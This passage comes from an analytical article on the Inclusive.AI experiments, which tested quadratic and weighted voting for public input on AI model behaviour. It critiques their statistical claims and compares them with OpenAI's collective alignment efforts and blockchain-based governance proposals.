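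According to the 2024 report's abstract, this combination "was rated the highest" for how democratic the process seemed. OpenAI similarly reported that participants considered a method more democratic and fair if it showed how strongly people felt and gave everyone an equal say.

The data support the part about an equal say, but they can't support the part about strength of feeling, because weighted voting also lets people show how strongly they feel. One participant praised the vote for "measuring the degree of my preference as opposed to just true or false", which could describe either method.

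The best evidence for combining quadratic voting with equal power is the result on having a voice. However, quadratic voting scored lower on other measures, and the papers don't report whether it still did so when power was equal. Coppedge and colleagues point out that different ideas of democracy can conflict, so one voting arrangement could seem more equal but less liberal than another. To call one arrangement the most democratic overall, the team would have needed to decide in advance how to weigh the measures, then compare the four groups on the combined score. Neither paper reports such a test.

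Participants did not choose between the arrangements, because each person saw only one. Someone who called quadratic voting fair was therefore comparing it with other votes in their life, or with nothing. Showing each person one arrangement helped keep them from guessing which method the researchers favored. But quadratic voting may have seemed fairer because it was new to participants, or because of how it was explained, if they learned that it was meant to help minorities. A follow-up in which people tried both methods and then picked one would better show what they want.

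### Influence for marginalized participants

Participants could feel heard without having influence. The 2026 paper claims that quadratic voting gave marginalized participants more influence, but the study had no majority group and no one-person-one-vote election for comparison. Of the four conditions, weighted voting with equal power came closest to such an election, but it let people split their vote between options.

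The team could have approximated the missing election by recounting the equal-power ballots, with one vote for each person's favorite option. It would also have needed a measure of influence, such as how often the option that marginalized voters preferred won. Neither paper reports this analysis. Sharma describes the claim better in a quote published by Penn State, "The aim is to balance the tension between majority rule and minority protection", because he presents that balance as a goal.

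Sharma and colleagues also warn that quadratic voting may give small groups more weight than their share of the population justifies. The experiment provides no more evidence of this risk than of the benefit. They add that people may like a voting method less when the topic is controversial or culturally sensitive.

### Fake accounts and manipulation

The team also warned that people could cheat in a public version of Inclusive.AI by opening many accounts or running bots, which researchers call a Sybil attack. Under equal power, this is a problem for either voting method because every new account receives tokens. Quadratic voting adds a second problem if people can move tokens between accounts. Someone with 16 tokens in one account can give an option only 4 votes, but they could give it 16 by spreading the tokens across 16 accounts. The square root therefore limits voters with many tokens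 only if the system knows which accounts belong to the same person.

Buying votes is worthwhile for the same reason. In the 2024 report, Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a black market in votes is hard to suppress under quadratic voting. They add that language models simulating the voters could be prevented from trading, although replacing voters with models would leave out the people the platform is supposed to include.

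Someone could also manipulate participants before the vote by misleading them in the discussion. The team suggests software that filters offensive language but warns that it might censor legitimate posts. Such a filter would also do little to stop false claims made in polite language.

The team proposes biometric or physical identity checks to guard against fake accounts. These would conflict with another of the platform's attractions, the option to take part under a pseudonym. About 16% of participants declined to name a political party. According to the team, most of them were from the Global South, where revealing political ties can be risky. Some of the people Inclusive.AI is most meant to reach might not be willing to provide a fingerprint or passport to vote.

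## The second experiment and the published paper, 2024 to 2026

The image experiment covered only one topic, and the team cautioned that a voting method's appeal might depend on the topic. Its next experiment was on how an AI model should describe a political debate, a more divisive topic. Sharma and colleagues posted the results in October 2024 and published a revised version in 2025 at AIES, an academic conference on AI and ethics. OpenAI's grant also paid for this experiment, but the participants came from the general US public, not from underserved groups.

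The team began by interviewing ten American journalists and media scholars. It showed them video of a debate between Donald Trump and Joe Biden, asked how they would report on it, and then showed them ChatGPT's description of the same footage. The interviews also helped the team choose a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate for the main experiment.

The team recruited the 114 participants for that experiment through CloudResearch, an online service that finds people for research studies. They had to be adults living in the United States who used generative AI, and each received $30. About 51% were Democrats, 22% Republicans and most of the rest independents. In this group, 56% had a bachelor's degree, compared with 73% in the image experiment.

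Participants read GPT-4's description of the clip, told a chatbot whether they found it useful, and discussed it in a live group chat. They then voted under the same four arrangements as before, with 27 to 30 people in each. According to the team, the platform assigned people to an arrangement only after the discussions. In this respect the design was better than that of the image experiment, which used separate forums.

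### Journalists and the public

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the journalists emphasized emotion and narrative, while the public prioritized factual clarity, objectivity and emotional neutrality. The journalists did find ChatGPT's description flat. One thought it was factually correct but left out the personal attacks and drama, and lacked the storytelling to hold an audience. Another thought it left out the speakers' tone and some background on the issues.

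Members of the public often asked for facts, including quotes, side-by-side comparisons of the candidates' plans, and checks on their claims. One suggested highlighting false statements in red and true ones in green. Some liked the calm tone, and one praised "the ability to get beyond the arguing".

But the two groups overlapped more than the conclusion suggests. Some participants made the same complaint as the journalists, including one who objected that the description never mentioned when candidates were "rude, interrupting, or angry". Others thought describing emotions would help people who can't see or hear the video well. Participants disagreed about fact-checking, and one said that "even fact-checkers can be biased". The journalists considered fact-checking essential to their work.

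The team also asked the two groups different questions. It asked the journalists how they would turn a debate into a report, which invites thoughts about story and audience, and it asked the public whether a summary was useful. The journalists didn't vote, so the two groups' votes can't be compared either.

### Every group ranked the options the same way

The ballot had four options, which the team drew from a pilot with 20 people. The options were to keep the current model, have it give more specific facts, add a feedback loop with users, or have it analyze the speakers' emotions and sentiment. The table gives the average percentage of tokens that participants put on each option. The last row is calculated from the others.

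| Group | People | Current model | More specific facts | Feedback loop | Emotions and sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal power | 29 | 8.1 | 43.0 | 15.2 | 26.0 |
| Quadratic, 20/80 power | 30 | 11.9 | 32.7 | 21.9 | 30.8 |
| Weighted, equal power | 27 | 11.9 | 39.4 | 19.0 | 29.3 |
| Weighted, 20/80 power | 28 | 14.0 | 40.4 | 18.8 | 24.2 |
| All participants | 114 | 11.5 | 38.8 | 18.7 | 27.6 |

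The option for more specific facts ranked first in every group, followed by emotions, the feedback loop and the current model. The emotions option received more than a quarter of the tokens, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public wanted emotional neutrality.

The voting method made almost no difference to the vote. No option's average share differed by more than three points between weighted and quadratic voting. Yet Sharma and colleagues write in the conference abstract that voting methods "significantly influence outcomes". Neither version of the paper reports a test of whether the method changed the vote. The claim is easier to defend if "outcomes" means the participants' ratings of the process.

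The team also argues that the people with extra tokens influenced the result, citing the narrower gap between emotions and the feedback loop under 20/80 power. The gap shrank from 10.7 points to 8.9 under quadratic voting and from 10.3 to 5.4 under weighted voting. But these averages again count everyone equally, so they can't show that extra tokens gave anyone extra influence.

Republicans and Democrats may have differed. Republicans put less on specific facts (p = 0.084) and more on the feedback loop (p = 0.054), but neither result meets the usual cutoff of 0.05, and the sample included only about 25 Republicans.

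### What replicated and what reversed

*Engaging people in ethical AI development*, Sharma's 2024 doctoral dissertation, presents image generation and the analysis of other media as two uses of one platform. The two experiments shared the voting arrangements and many of the survey measures, so it makes sense to compare their ratings. In the table, "none reported" means that no effect appears in the papers. There may have been none, or the team may have left it out.

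| Effect | Image experiment | Political-video experiment |
|---|---|---|
| **Quadratic instead of weighted voting** | | |
| Political equality | +0.26 (p = 0.058) | +0.49 (p = 0.037) |
| Liberal democracy | −0.21 (p = 0.059) | +0.25 (p = 0.036) |
| The voting method was fair | +0.39 (p = 0.037) | none reported |
| Civil liberties | −0.20 (p = 0.022) | none reported |
| Participatory democracy | −0.22 (p = 0.044) | none reported |
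| **Equal instead of 20/80 power** | | |
| Less concern about unexpected outcomes | 0.97 (p < 0.001) | 0.40 (p = 0.038) |
| Political equality | none reported | +0.81 (p < 0.001) |
| Electoral democracy | +0.28 (p = 0.001) | none reported |

The link between quadratic voting and political equality appeared in both experiments. It is weak in each, but agreement between two separate samples is better evidence than either result alone. Pooling the two estimates gives a p-value of about 0.007.

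Quadratic voting lowered the liberal democracy rating in the image experiment and raised it in the video experiment, and the average of the two effects is close to zero. If the true effect were the same in both, a gap this wide would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time, or roughly 4% after allowing for comparisons on all ten V-Dem measures. The reversal may well be real, but the topic, the population and the recruitment method all changed at once, and the data can't separate their effects. The conference version keeps the claim that quadratic voting strengthened perceptions of liberal democracy, but only the 2024 preprint gives the coefficient.

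Equal power did well in both experiments, although mostly on different measures. The only effect the team reports in both is that people with equal power worried less about unexpected outcomes. In the video experiment, this effect came almost entirely from the group with both quadratic voting and equal power. Based on a calculation from the published coefficients, that group scored about a point better than each of the other three, which were roughly level. This is strange because equal power should reassure people most under weighted voting, where the 20/80 split matters most.

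The same group gave the lowest average rating for maintaining order, 3.89 out of 5, while the other three groups' averages ranged from 3.93 to 4.17. The differences are small, but they don't support the 2026 paper's suggestion that order is a particular strength of quadratic voting with equal power.

People who trusted AI again rated the process more highly, with correlations of about 0.44, compared with 0.3 in the first experiment. However, people who saw greater risks in AI also gave higher ratings, including for deliberative democracy (0.51) and civil liberties (0.44). A habit of agreeing with survey statements could explain both patterns, while enthusiasm for AI would not explain the second.

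As in the first experiment, people also started out positive when talking with the chatbot and became more critical in the group discussion. The votes are not comparable, because the only option that appeared on both ballots was keeping the current model, which did badly each time.

Sharma and colleagues do not cite the video experiment in the 2026 paper. They list political topics as future work, even though they had published a study on a political topic the year before. A reader of the 2026 paper alone would not learn that one of its findings about quadratic voting had already failed to hold up.

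### What OpenAI did next

In its January 2024 review, OpenAI promised pilots with the grant teams' prototypes and noted which voting methods Inclusive.AI's participants considered fair. Three months later, in OpenAI's talk *Collective Alignment* (2024), the product manager Teddy Lee said that the company was incorporating "a number of the grant prototypes" into how it develops and releases models. Lee described five of the ten projects, but not Inclusive.AI.

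OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later study of the Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining their choices. An AI model also ranked the answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time.

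OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the document, partly with the help of AI. Internal reviewers then adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with the participants.

Public input therefore led OpenAI to revise its rules, but unlike in an Inclusive.AI vote, participants judged answers separately, without a group discussion, and had no vote on the changes. This makes it easier to consult people in many countries, since they don't need to be online together or understand a voting system. It also leaves the company free to reject whatever it doesn't like. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI's account of how it maintains the document, describes collective alignment as something the company is still investing in.

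No published source shows that a vote on Inclusive.AI changed a model. The team's papers and OpenAI's posts report no such change, and Penn State's account of the 2026 paper described the platform as a system the researchers had "proposed". Some participants in the video experiment doubted that companies would carry out the result. They suggested government guidelines requiring companies to do so and to give auditors proof.

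### A button for challenging the AI

In the 2026 paper, Sharma and colleagues propose adding a "Challenge this Response" button to products such as ChatGPT. A user who found an answer biased, unclear or harmful could press it to open a discussion, where people would offer alternatives and vote on improvements to the model. Over time, the system would collect these preferences by subject, such as health or politics, and developers could use them to adjust the model.

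The button would let users choose what to discuss, which they could not do in either experiment. But it would mostly attract people who dislike an answer, because satisfied users have no reason to press it. A vote among them could then approve a change that most users don't want. Another of the team's ideas, a rotating panel of randomly chosen participants similar to a jury, would help with this.

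The team also plans to compare its process with three alternatives: top-down moderation, crowd voting without discussion, and audits by experts alone. The team would measure trust, transparency and how well each process corrects errors. These comparisons would provide the control groups that the image experiment lacked. Measuring corrections would also show whether the process improves a model's answers, which fairness ratings can't show.

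One proposed test case is misleading information about vaccine safety, which patients, public health experts and ethicists would discuss together. Another is an AI that misinterprets a politician's statement on video. This second case is close to the experiment the team had already run, but it has a clear error to correct.

### Community votes on AI in 2026

In their August 2026 survey of blockchain and AI research, Allen and colleagues conclude that community governance of AI alignment "has been explored but not put into practice". They cite the difficulty of combining many people's values and the centralized structure of AI companies, which have little commercial reason to give up control.

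Some projects have gone further than Inclusive.AI. In Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment involving the AI company Anthropic, members of the public suggested principles for a model and voted on them. Researchers then trained a model on the resulting principles, and it showed less social bias than one trained on the standard principles.

Blockchain technology has not solved the problem of making a company comply with a vote. Smart contracts can pay out a DAO's money after a vote because the money is on the blockchain, but a company's AI model is not. Allen and colleagues discuss a system in which developers would put down a deposit and lose it if they failed to prove that they had trained a model as the community decided. Existing methods for verifying how a model was trained are far from able to handle the most advanced models. Token holders in some blockchain-based AI networks, such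 as Bittensor, can vote on how to run the network and distribute rewards, but not on how the models behave.

A community could avoid the problem by adapting a freely available model itself, without needing a company's consent. Allen and colleagues think this is becoming more realistic as open models improve. Different communities could then vote on different versions, though each would still have to decide who counts as a member and keep out fake accounts.
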